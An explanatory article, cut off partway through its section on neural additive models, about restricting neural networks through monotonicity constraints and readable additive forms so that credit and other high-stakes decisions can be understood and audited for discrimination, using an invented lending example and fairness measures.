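# Restricting neural networks by hand so that their decisions can be understood and checked for discrimination

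## What it means to restrict a model and to audit its decisions

Restricting a neural network means limiting in advance what it may learn from data. An unrestricted network learns whatever patterns in its examples help it to predict. People who restrict a network choose some of these patterns themselves, deciding, for instance, that a missed payment can only ever count against a borrower. The practice matters most where a model's output determines whether someone gets a loan, a job interview or release on bail, because somebody will later want to know why the decision came out as it did and whether it was discriminatory. An audit is meant to answer those questions. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system against a set list of criteria.

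### How a network arrives at a score

Suppose a lender has files on several thousand past borrowers. Each file records the borrower's income, how many months they were overdue on earlier debts, their postcode, and whether they repaid the loan. The lender wants a formula that turns a new applicant's income, overdue months and postcode into a score from 0 to 100, with high scores for people likely to repay. It will lend to anyone who scores 60 or more.

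A neural network is one way to get such a formula. It consists of layers of small units, each of which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products and a constant together. The unit passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each layer feeds the next, and a final unit turns its inputs into the score. The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. During training, the computer scores a past borrower, compares the score with what that borrower actually did, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds through the files, the scores track repayment fairly well.

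With three inputs, two layers of sixteen units and one output unit, the network has 353 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. Anyone with access can print all of them, but no single number is the weight given to months overdue. Each of the sixteen units in the first layer multiplies months overdue by its own weight, then adds the result to weighted income and postcode. A unit that outputs zero for a high earner may be active for a low earner, so an extra month overdue can lower one applicant's score by ten points and leave another's unchanged. Training again from a different random start would also produce a different set of 353 numbers, with similar scores for most people and perhaps quite different ones for a few. An unsuccessful applicant who asks why can therefore see the whole calculation and still not learn the reason.

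*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, trained its models by logistic regression, which gives each input one weight, and gave interpretability as one reason. A model that is not interpretable is usually called a "black box". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that the phrase covers two situations. A model may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as deep networks tend to be, or its owner may keep it secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. Disclosing a model ends the secrecy but does not make a complicated model easier to comprehend.

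Here are ten invented applicants, with the scores that the lender's network might give them.

| Applicant | Income ($1,000s) | Months overdue | Postcode | Group | Score | Decision | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 52 | 0 | North | A | 86 | approve | yes |
| Ben | 38 | 1 | North | A | 67 | approve | yes |
| Carl | 30 | 2 | North | A | 61 | approve | no |
| Dora | 30 | 4 | North | A | 65 | approve | yes |
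| Emil | 24 | 5 | South | A | 21 | refuse | no |
| Fay | 52 | 0 | South | B | 72 | approve | yes |
| Gus | 38 | 1 | South | B | 51 | refuse | yes |
| Hana | 45 | 0 | North | B | 74 | approve | yes |
| Ivo | 30 | 2 | South | B | 38 | refuse | no |
| Jun | 24 | 3 | South | B | 25 | refuse | no |

The network receives only income, months overdue and postcode. "Group" stands for a characteristic such as race, which the lender is not allowed to use. The last column exists only because the example is invented. A real lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have paid.

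Two things in the table look wrong. First, Dora scores higher than Carl, though she has the same income and postcode and twice as many overdue months. Some quirk of the old files produced this result. Real models pick up such quirks too. Lipton retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. In the records they did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Second, Gus matches Ben in everything but postcode, yet only Ben gets the loan.

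A designer can rule such things out by fixing the direction in which an input may move the score, so that extra months overdue never raise it (a monotonicity constraint). A designer can instead build the network from parts that a person can read, such as one curve per input, and add the curves to get the score. Or people can write a rule, such as "approve anyone with no months overdue and an income above $40,000", and impose it on the network during training or on its output afterwards. These restrictions differ greatly in how much they reveal about the model. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which a person understands how all the inputs act together to models with only a light constraint on their form. Her example of a light constraint is that the output must rise with one of the inputs.

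### What counts as discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of that attribute. The lender would do this if it required a score of 70 from group B but only 60 from group A. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face leaves a protected group worse off without a legitimate reason. Unequal results alone therefore don't establish disparate impact, because a lender may still defend its rule by showing that it serves a real business need.

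American courts recognise disparate impact in employment and housing cases, but its standing in credit cases is disputed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the credit rules, abandoned it in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) covers neutral criteria only when a lender intends them as proxies for a protected characteristic. Two organisations sued over the change in October, as Rouzer (2026) announced on behalf of their lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

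That rule turns on the idea of a proxy, and so does much of the technical debate. The lender has already removed the group column from the network's inputs, which researchers call blindness. Few of them think it enough, because a learning algorithm can often rebuild the missing attribute from the inputs that remain. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared the definitions in circulation and concluded that there is no single clear one, but two of the elements he identified do most of the work. He calls one of them capacity, meaning how well the input predicts the protected attribute. In the table, guessing "A" for North and "B" for South is right for eight people out of ten. The other element is use, which one can test by holding every other input still and changing only the suspect:

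score(38, 1, North) = 67, but score(38, 1, South) = 51.

A workable definition of a proxy is an input, or combination of inputs, that carries information about the protected attribute and influences the decision. Postcode meets both conditions here. The first condition alone would be far too broad, since nearly everything about a person correlates a little with race. Even the two together can include cases that don't seem discriminatory. In Tschantz's example, a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race and determines the prediction of sickle-cell anaemia, yet it would be odd to call a doctor's use of it discrimination. Combinations of inputs make proxies harder to identify. The language a family speaks at home reveals little about immigration unless one also knows the country, and a network can form such combinations internally without anyone having listed them.

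Other definitions leave the inputs aside and count results. Statistical parity requires equal approval rates in the groups, or equal average scores:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).

The network approves four of the five people in group A and two of the five in group B, so the approval rates, 80% and 40%, differ by 40 percentage points. The average scores are 60 and 52. Some auditors instead use the ratio of the rates, which is one half here. This is well below four fifths, which Hardt, Price and Srebro mention as a legal rule of thumb in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

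Hardt and his co-authors think little of statistical parity. As a remedy they proposed equal opportunity, which makes the same comparison only among people who deserve the favourable decision, in this case those who would repay:

P(approved | A, would repay) = P(approved | B, would repay).

In group A, Ana, Ben and Dora would repay, and all three get loans, a rate of 100%. In group B, Fay, Gus and Hana would repay, but only Fay and Hana get loans, a rate of 67%. The network fails on this measure too.

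Equal opportunity and statistical parity require different changes to the lender's decisions. If the lender approves Gus, it satisfies equal opportunity, because 100% of those who would repay get loans in both groups, but it still fails statistical parity, because the approval rates are 80% and 60%. If it instead lends to Ivo and Jun, who will default, the approval rates are 80% in both groups, but Gus is still refused a loan he would repay. This illustrates the first objection Hardt and colleagues raise against statistical parity, that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They also object that where groups repay at different rates, statistical parity rules out lending based on even a perfect forecast of who will repay. In this invented example, three in five people in each group would repay, so lending based on a perfect forecast would satisfy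 both measures.

Equal opportunity has a practical weakness of its own. It depends on the "would repay" column, which no real lender could fill in for Gus.

### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor may have only a record of past decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, relies largely on such records. It requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, with selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race, and the city's rules call for historical data when enough exists. Cen and Alur, who use the law as their case study, note that auditors may not infer a missing race or sex, so candidates who left the question blank are not counted. An auditor with only the lender's past decisions could find the gap between 80% and 40%, but ten applicants would be far too few to show anything about a real lender. The New York rules require statistical significance but don't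 explain how an auditor should establish it.

An auditor can learn much more if allowed to query the model, by making up applicants, submitting them and reading off the scores. For example, the auditor could resubmit Gus with a North postcode. This is usually called black-box access, and Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. They argue that every auditor should have at least this much access, because the evidence concerns the actual model in use, the same test works on any kind of model, the company reveals few secrets, and the auditor can try cases that have not come up yet. They also concede that queries miss some things, above all the developers' intentions, on which a finding of disparate treatment may depend.

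Access to the internals, or white-box access, adds the weights and everything the network computes on the way to a score. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than queries. An auditor may also get the training data, which can suggest where to look, for example if it includes very few past borrowers from South. But training data cannot establish how the model behaves, because the same data can produce many different models. Cen and Alur stress that these models may differ in fairness as well as accuracy. The terms for types of access are not quite standard. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* classifies training data as "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and source code, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access.

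The 2026 paper also says that access typically depends on the party's role. The company that built the model can see everything. A firm that deploys someone else's model has logs and settings but no weights, and an outside regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong can observe only inputs and outputs. The parties with the most reason to be suspicious thus tend to have the least information. Restricting a network to make it readable doesn't help an auditor who isn't allowed to inspect it.

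### Following, proving and detecting

Discussions of "transparent" or "interpretable" models often fail to distinguish three questions: whether a person can follow the model, whether anyone can prove that it has a stated property, and whether anyone can detect discrimination in it.

Following a model can mean more than one thing. In Lipton's strictest sense, a person could work through the whole calculation from the inputs and weights in reasonable time. In a looser sense, each part has a meaning of its own, even if nobody can hold all the parts in mind at once. Researchers still use this distinction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026), a comparison of readable methods, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can trace a case from top to bottom, and counts linear models as readable part by part. Lipton himself was sceptical that any type of model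 is readable by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, may be harder to follow than a compact network. Single weights can also mislead. In his example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and infancy.

A proof must cover every possible input, including applicants who have never existed. Consider the property that an extra month overdue never raises the score. Carl and Dora are a counterexample, which is enough to disprove it for the lender's network. Without a counterexample, even a million queries with no violation would not prove the property, unless there were few enough possible applicants to test them all. The model's structure can provide a proof, even if we don't understand what the model does in general. A network with thousands of weights can be guaranteed never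 to raise the score for an extra month overdue and still be as hard to understand as before.

Detecting discrimination requires facts about people that may not be in the model. Suppose the lender replaces its network with a rule that approves everyone who lives in North. The rule is easy to follow, and it provably has the property about overdue months because it ignores them. But it gives loans to 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and someone who read the rule without knowing who lives where would not notice the disparity. Nobody can follow the original network, and it lacks the property, but anyone who has its decisions and the group labels can see that its approval rates are unequal.

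Reading a model may still help people find bias in it. Rudin holds that possible bias can be much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model than in a black box. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on bank regulation, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that complexity makes biases more likely to go unnoticed. It is plausible that people detect discrimination more easily in a model they can follow, but only a test with actual readers can show whether they do.

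They disagree about what to do. Rudin wants people to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and to build models with a readable form from the start. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let financial firms use complex models that perform better, with adequate safeguards. This approach includes tools that explain such models after training, though Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are inaccurate and unstable. Hardt and colleagues test a model using only its predictions, the true outcomes and the group labels. When a model fails, they adjust its decisions without changing the model itself.

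## Fixing the direction in which an input may act

A monotonicity constraint is a rule that a lender can set before anyone trains a network, such as that more overdue months never raise the score if nothing else changes. A network that always follows this rule is monotone in overdue months. If Dora differs from Carl only in having more overdue months, the network never scores her above him. The lender fixes only the direction of the effect, and training still determines how much an overdue month lowers the score and for which applicants.

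### The case for a fixed direction

The promise covers every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the lender's files. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, treats it as a norm rather than a statistical finding, so a model that breaks it is inadmissible even if it predicts well or has a good average over a test set. Tan adopts this strict version as a commitment and does not claim that regulators require it. In practice, lenders tend to fix directions for the features on a scorecard, such as a borrower's average use of a credit limit, rather than for every raw number used to calculate them.

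Most people also have firm views about the cases that the promise rules out. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, give the example of a college that admits student X over student Y, although Y has the higher score and the two are otherwise equal. People can object to that decision without knowing what a weight is. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, write that guaranteed monotonicity helps users trust and understand a model, and You, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, call such models more interpretable and easier to debug. Their experiments measure accuracy and computing time, but they don't test what users understand. An applicant can still understand the promise, even without understanding the network behind it.

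Training data can also show an input acting in the wrong direction. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, observed that default rates in credit data do not always rise with the number of late payments. They suggest two reasons. Lenders sell bad accounts to collection agencies, whose aggressive methods get some of the debts paid. And people with a default on record struggle to get credit, so few of them appear in the sample. A network trained on such data can rate an obviously risky borrower as safe, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, add a statistical reason. Few people have many late payments, and each additional one adds less risk than the one before, so a little noise can reverse the trend at the high end. They would enforce some directions even when the data contradict them. They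 argue that old mistakes should never count more than recent ones, because people ought to have the chance to improve.

The constraint therefore puts human judgement into a model, and the result can only be as good as that judgement. Liu and colleagues expect a gain in accuracy only where the direction agrees with the truth. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2023) cites Wang and Gupta for the hope that monotonicity can build ethical principles into a model, but it can build in unethical ones just as firmly. Following earlier work, You and colleagues constrained a model's predictions of people's incomes to rise with education, weekly hours, capital gains and "the gender wage gap", which presumably means that being a man could never lower the prediction.

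### Some inputs, all inputs, and pairs of inputs

To state the constraint exactly, it helps to turn every constrained input so that more of it should raise the score. The lender replaces months overdue with its negative, which one might call punctuality. Let S be the set of constrained inputs. A score f is monotone in S if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every input i in S, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other input j.

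Under partial monotonicity, the lender would put income and punctuality in S and leave out postcode, since postcodes have no natural order. Carl and Dora are the only pair among the ten applicants who violate this condition. It does not constrain Ben and Gus, who differ in postcode, or two neighbours when one has the higher income and the other has the cleaner record.

Constraining every input requires a direction for each, and people may not know which to choose. In *Monotonic Networks*, Sill (1997) predicted corporate bond ratings from ten financial ratios and constrained all ten ratios, although the Wall Street firm that supplied the data had not disclosed what they were. Sill took the directions from the signs of the weights in a linear model of the same data, so the constraints did not express anyone's prior judgement.

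Some judgements concern two inputs at once. A payment that is 90 days late should hurt an applicant at least as much as one that is 30 days late, and separate constraints on the two counts do not ensure this. Let f now be the predicted risk of default, a the number of long delays and b the number of short ones. Pairwise monotonicity requires that

f(a, b + c) ≤ f(a + c, b) for every c > 0,

so that c extra long delays add at least as much risk as c extra short ones. In the weak form, which Chen and Ye introduced for credit scoring in 2022, the inequality has to hold only where a = b. Their example is applications for credit, recent and old. One recent application should count for more than one old one, but nobody can say whether five recent and no old ones are worse than two recent and three old. In the strong form the inequality holds for all a and b. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address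 Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, consider the strong form right when one event is simply more serious, as a felony is compared with a misdemeanour.

The difference has practical consequences. In their 2023 paper they trained a model on a public credit dataset with three counts of late payments, by length of delay. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, and it satisfies the weak form. These are the amounts that each count adds to the risk:

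| Length of delay | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 days or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower might already have one delay of 60–89 days and one of more than 90, and now be a month behind on another payment. Paying at once brings the total to 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. Waiting another month turns the new delay into a second one of 60–89 days, for a total of 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so the borrower improves their standing by paying later.

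This happens because the curves flatten. A second medium delay adds only 0.3, while a first short one adds 0.8, and because the model sums separate curves, neither amount can depend on the other count. Chen and Ye prove that if the curve for the more serious event becomes flat at any point, the strong form forces the curve for the less serious event to be flat everywhere. They therefore replace the separate curves for these inputs with a joint model of the three counts. The joint model puts the borrower at 3.1 for paying now and 3.2 for waiting.

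### Building the direction into the network

The oldest method is to forbid negative weights. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces it to Archer and Wang in 1993. Suppose an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes. Each unit in the first layer multiplies income by a weight of zero or more and adds the same constant as before, so no unit's total falls. ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, never turns a higher total into a lower output, so no unit's output falls either. The second layer therefore receives inputs at least as high as before, and the same reasoning applies to it and every later layer, so the score cannot fall. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) presents this argument as a formal induction over layers.

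The direction of postcode's effect doesn't need to be fixed, so its weights in the first layer may have any sign. All the weights in later layers must still be non-negative, because the effects of income and punctuality pass through them too. Ordinary training would push some of these weights below zero. Designers avoid this by training a number z that can take any value and using z², |z| or eᶻ as the weight.

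Sill's network of 1997 consists of planes, maxima and minima. Each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, in which the constrained inputs have positive weights (Sill used the exponential trick). The units form groups. Each group outputs its largest value, and the network outputs the smallest of the group values:

f(x) = min over groups k of [ max over units j in group k of (w⁽ᵏʲ⁾·x − t⁽ᵏʲ⁾) ].

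If a constrained input rises, every sum rises, and so do the maxima of the sums and the minimum of those maxima. Maxima of planes produce surfaces that curve upwards and minima produce surfaces that curve downwards, so a network with both can follow a function that curves upwards in some places and downwards in others.

Sill proved that, with enough groups, such a network can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes as closely as desired. The proof lays a fine grid over the input space and assigns a group to each grid point. One plane in the group is flat, at the height of the target function at that point. The others are steep enough to rise above the function's highest value once any input exceeds the grid point's by a full grid step. At a given x, a group can therefore output a value no higher than that maximum only if its grid point lies above x or less than one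 step below it in every input. The minimum over all groups then lies between the function's values at the two grid points that enclose x, and a finer grid brings these values closer together.

The theorem establishes what the network can represent but does not guarantee that training will find it. During training, each past borrower affects only the plane that sets the output for that borrower, so a plane that never sets any output never improves. Liu and colleagues report that the design does not work well in practice, but according to Tan, a smoothed version has since fixed the problem.

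You and colleagues, at Google, built networks from look-up tables. One component is the calibrator, a broken line for a single input. The designer fixes some points along the horizontal axis, and training sets the height at each, under the condition that no height is lower than the one before. Another component is the lattice, a table with a value for each corner of a cube. With income and punctuality both scaled to run from 0 to 1, there are four corners, which might have these values:

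(0, 0) → 0.1, (1, 0) → 0.5, (0, 1) → 0.6, (1, 1) → 0.9.

The model interpolates for everyone in between, so an applicant halfway along both scales gets the average of the four corner values, 0.525. The conditions 0.1 ≤ 0.5 and 0.6 ≤ 0.9 are enough to make the output rise with income. At any point in the square, the slope in income is a weighted average of the slopes along the two edges where only income changes, so it cannot be negative if neither of those slopes is.

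A lattice over 20 inputs would have more than a million corners. A deep lattice network therefore uses many small lattices, with calibrators and layers of weighted sums between them. If any input to a lattice has a fixed direction, the lattice's output also has a fixed direction in the next layer. After each training step, the software moves any parameters that violate the inequalities back to values that satisfy them.

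Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, leave the signs of the weights alone and limit the steepness of the network instead. They scale the weights down so that the output of a network g never changes by more than λ when one input changes by one unit (a Lipschitz limit). Then they add a straight line for each constrained input:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σxᵢ, summing over the inputs i in S.

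The slope of g in any input lies between −λ and λ, so adding λ gives a slope between 0 and 2λ, which is never negative. Suppose λ is 5 points per month, and g gives Carl 61 and Dora 65. Dora has two more overdue months, so the added term lowers her score by 10 points more than Carl's, and Carl finishes 6 points ahead. Training cannot put Dora ahead, because g can score her at most 10 points higher than Carl over a two-month difference.

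Limiting the ordinary length of g's slope vector would also make the model monotone, but it would be too rigid. For f to be flat in both income and punctuality at the same point, g must have slope −λ in both, and that vector's length, λ√2, exceeds the limit. Nolte and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two applicants as the sum of the absolute differences in their inputs, which limits each slope separately. They designed the network to select particle collisions at CERN, where the interesting cases are by definition unlike the training data, and the guarantee holds just as well far from the data.

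Researchers are still varying these methods. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes a network that has a learned curve on each connection and uses exponentials to keep the curves rising. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a network that passes maxima like Sill's through further monotone networks before taking the minimum.

### Penalties, certificates and counterexamples

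No setting of the weights can break the promise in any of these networks, so the constraint is hard. A soft constraint leaves the network's form alone and changes only its training. Liu and colleagues, for example, draw 1,024 random points from the space of possible inputs at each training step and measure the slope in every constrained input. They then minimise

prediction error + k · average of max(0, −slope)².

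The penalty is zero for slopes in the right direction and grows with the steepness of slopes in the wrong direction. A larger k gives the penalty more weight relative to accuracy. The method is easy to add to any network, but it doesn't guarantee the right direction for applicants between the sampled points. Penalties that use only the training examples are even weaker. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that such penalties have trouble keeping the direction right away from the data.

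The violations that remain can be hard to find. Liu and colleagues used a penalty to train a network on records of criminal defendants, with 13 inputs, 4 of them constrained. For one defendant, they plotted the score against each of the four in turn, and the score moved in the right direction in all four plots. But by changing several inputs together, they found a hypothetical defendant whose values were the same or lower and whose score was higher. If the inputs are changed one at a time to get from one defendant to the other, at least one change must move the score the wrong way. The plots did not show this because each varied one input and kept the others at the first defendant's values. Using simulated data, Tan (2026) still found violations in networks trained with penalties but none in a network that was monotone by construction.

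A penalty becomes much more useful if someone checks the finished network. Liu and colleagues do this by mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for optimising over a mixture of continuous quantities and yes-or-no choices. It suits ReLU networks because each unit is either active or inactive, and once it is clear which units are active, the score is just a weighted sum of the inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope in income is

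Σ zᵢ aᵢ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is unit i's weight for income, aᵢ is the weight of that unit's output in the score, and zᵢ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Suppose there are two units, and an extra $1,000 of income adds 3 points through one and takes away 2 through the other. With both active the slope is 1, which is fine. With only the second active it is −2. The network is monotone in income unless some possible applicant activates the second unit without the first.

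The program has to settle such questions for all units at once. For each unit it has two inequalities that tie zᵢ to the inputs:

total ≤ u·zᵢ and total ≥ l·(1 − zᵢ),

where u and l are the highest and lowest totals the unit can reach. A positive total forces zᵢ to be 1, and a negative total forces it to be 0. The solver then finds the lowest slope that any permissible applicant can produce. If it is zero or more, that is a proof for every applicant. If not, Liu and colleagues increase k, train again and repeat the check until the network passes.

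The lender's small network has 32 hidden units and so more than four billion possible patterns of active and inactive units. Solvers can discard most patterns in bulk, but Liu and colleagues consider an exact answer impractical at around a thousand units. A solver that stops early still provides a lower bound on the slope, which is enough if the bound is zero or more. Deeper networks can be checked two layers at a time, because the whole network is monotone if each pair of layers is. However, a monotone network can still fail this test.

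A certificate applies to only one set of weights, so the lender needs a new certificate after retraining the network. Tan regards this as a reason to prefer networks that are monotone by construction. Another reason is that some methods estimate uncertainty by switching off random units and scoring the applicant again, and each of the resulting networks should be monotone too.

Sivaraman and colleagues use an automated theorem prover to search for counterexamples and then repair the predictions each time the model scores someone. When they tested ordinary networks, up to half the examples in a dataset about cars' fuel consumption had a counterexample, as did up to 98% in another dataset. To repair a score, the prover considers every hypothetical applicant who is the same as the real one except for equal or worse values on the constrained inputs. If the highest score it finds among them is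 above the real applicant's own, the real applicant receives that score instead. Carl would get at least 65, because Dora does. The repair can also lower scores, in which case Dora would get at most 61. The repaired score is always monotone, because improving on a constrained input can only add to the hypothetical applicants with whom the real one is compared.

The repair works for any ReLU network and reduced accuracy little or not at all in their tests. It takes a few seconds per prediction, whereas searching the fuel data for the worst pair of cars on one input took 48 minutes. But it takes longer on larger networks. Carl's score would also come from a hypothetical file, which would be awkward to explain to him.

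None of this yet extends fully to pairs of inputs. Chen and Ye enforce pairwise monotonicity with penalties on a grid of points and say that certification is not available.

### What monotone networks can represent

Forbidding negative weights in a ReLU network prevents the score from falling when an input rises, but it also restricts the network to convex functions. A function is convex if its graph, like a bowl, never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying ReLU to a convex function gives another convex function, so every layer's outputs are convex functions of the network's inputs.

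The square root is monotone but not convex, and Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, state that every such network misses it by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1, however large the network is. The figure is easy to derive. Suppose a network N is never more than c away from √x. Because N is convex,

N(1/4) ≤ ¾·N(0) + ¼·N(1) ≤ ¾·c + ¼·(1 + c) = ¼ + c.

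But √(1/4) is ½, so N(1/4) must be at least ½ − c. Both can be true only if c is 1/8 or more.

This is a serious limitation for a lender, because the score could rise with income at a steady or growing rate but never level off. A model of default risk would also have to give the second late payment at least as much weight as the first, but in Chen and Ye's data the first short delay added 0.8 and the second only 0.2.

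One way out is to change the activation function. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its total reaches zero and 0 otherwise, which is monotone but not convex. Two layers of unrestricted threshold units can fit any finite set of examples. With non-negative weights they cannot, as Mikulincer and Reichman show with a small example:

(2, 0) → 0, (0, 2) → 0, (1, 1) → 1.

A lender might require at least one point on each of two tests, so that a high mark on one cannot make up for a zero on the other. Take any threshold unit that is active at (1, 1). If it gives the first test at least as much weight as the second, it is also active at (2, 0); otherwise it is also active at (0, 2). Each unit's contribution at (1, 1) is therefore repeated at one of the other two points, so the outputs there must add up to at least 1 and cannot both be 0, as the lender's rule requires.

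This argument assumes that the output layer adds no constant. With a constant of −1, two units do fit the three examples: one checks whether the first mark is at least 1, the other checks the second, and the network adds the results and subtracts 1. A fourth example, (0, 0) → 0, rules this out as well. A unit that is active at (0, 0) is active everywhere, so whatever the constant,

N(2, 0) + N(0, 2) ≥ N(0, 0) + N(1, 1),

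and the examples would require 0 ≥ 1.

Four layers are enough to fit any set of examples that is itself monotone. Mikulincer and Reichman first put the examples in order of their target values. For each example, first-layer units check whether each of the applicant's inputs is at least as high as the example's, and a second-layer unit is active if all of them are. The third layer has a unit for each place in the order, which is active if the applicant matches or beats, on every input, at least one example at that place or higher. For each active third-layer unit, the last layer adds the increase in target value from the previous place. None of the weights is negative. In the lender's case, nearly all of this is unnecessary, leaving a unit that is active when both marks are at least 1.

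The same construction approximates any continuous monotone function when applied to a fine enough grid of points. Earlier constructions needed more layers as the number of inputs grew. Mikulincer and Reichman left open whether three layers would be enough.

Threshold units are hard to train because their output is flat except at the jump, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the error. In practice, designers used S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. These flatten at both ends, which slows training, and a network made of them can only produce outputs within a fixed range.

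Sartor and colleagues proved in 2025 that four layers with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function if the activations alternate between ReLU and −ReLU(−x). ReLU is flat on the left and rises on the right. The graph of −ReLU(−x) is the same shape rotated 180 degrees about the origin, so it is still monotone but rises on the left and is flat on the right. Applying one after the other produces a ramp that is flat at both ends, and large weights make the ramp steep enough to approximate a threshold.

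The second kind of activation does not have to be built into the network. If two successive layers have no positive weights and an ordinary ReLU between them, the minus signs turn the ReLU into its rotated version and then cancel. A network with an even number of such layers is therefore monotone, and four layers are enough to approximate any continuous monotone function. ReLU networks with no negative weights can represent only the convex ones.

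Training such a network is delicate, because with unlucky starting values a whole layer outputs zero and learning stops. Their practical version therefore lets the weights have any sign. Each layer computes

W⁺·ReLU(x) + W⁻·ReLU(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The first term rises with x because both of its factors do their usual work. In the second, ReLU(−x) falls as x rises, and the negative weight turns the fall into a rise.

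A monotone network may need far more units than an unrestricted one to represent the same function. Mikulincer and Reichman found monotone sets of n examples for which a monotone threshold network needs at least n units in its first layer, while an unrestricted network needs a number of units that grows only like √n. Their strongest result concerns a monotone function of d inputs that an unrestricted threshold network can approximate to any fixed accuracy with a number of units that grows like a power of d. Any network with non-negative weights that stays within ½ of this function needs at least e^(d^α) units for some α above zero, which is exponentially more when d is large.

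The proof borrows from the theory of logic circuits, where small circuits can compute some monotone functions with NOT gates, but enormously larger ones are needed without them. Negative weights correspond to the NOT gates. The function used in the proof comes from graph theory, and nothing suggests that credit risk behaves like it. The result also applies only to networks in which every unit is monotone. It does not cover Liu and colleagues' certified networks, which may contain negative weights as long as the output's slope has the required sign for each constrained input.

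## Building a network from parts that people can read

Even if a network is monotone in overdue months, Gus cannot learn from it why the lender turned him down. Rudin would have the lender use a readable model instead of explaining this one afterwards. She thinks the meaning of "readable" depends on the field, but that it usually involves limiting the model's form, for instance to a few if-then rules or a sum of separate effects.

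### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin means the most common kind of explanation, a simpler model trained to imitate the black box. If the imitation matched the black box for every applicant, the lender could use it instead. But an imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives a false account of one decision in ten, so she thinks people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

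Two models can also make similar predictions from different variables. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. Because race correlates with both, a model built to imitate one of these could reproduce its predictions fairly well using race, and race would then appear to be the reason for a prediction made without it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

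These objections apply to imitations of a black box, but not to every statement about one. For example, the statement "extra overdue months never raise the score" can be exactly true of a network without being a substitute for it.

The argument also depends on readable models being accurate, since few lenders would give up a much better model to get a readable one. Rudin holds that complicated and simple models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful columns. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 items of information. The first rule predicts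 arrest for men aged 18 to 20, so a reader can see that it uses sex.

Rudin offers a reason to expect such models elsewhere. A limited amount of data usually leaves many models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and its members differ a lot, it probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture about typical data, and even if it holds, the lender still has to find the simple model. That can take much more computing and expert time than training a black box, but Rudin considers a flawed decision about someone's liberty or health worse than the extra work. She concedes that some high-stakes task might need a black box, though she hasn't encountered such a task.

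### One curve per input

An additive model is one of the readable forms she recommends. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, built one out of neural networks. Each input gets a small network of its own, and the model adds up their outputs:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

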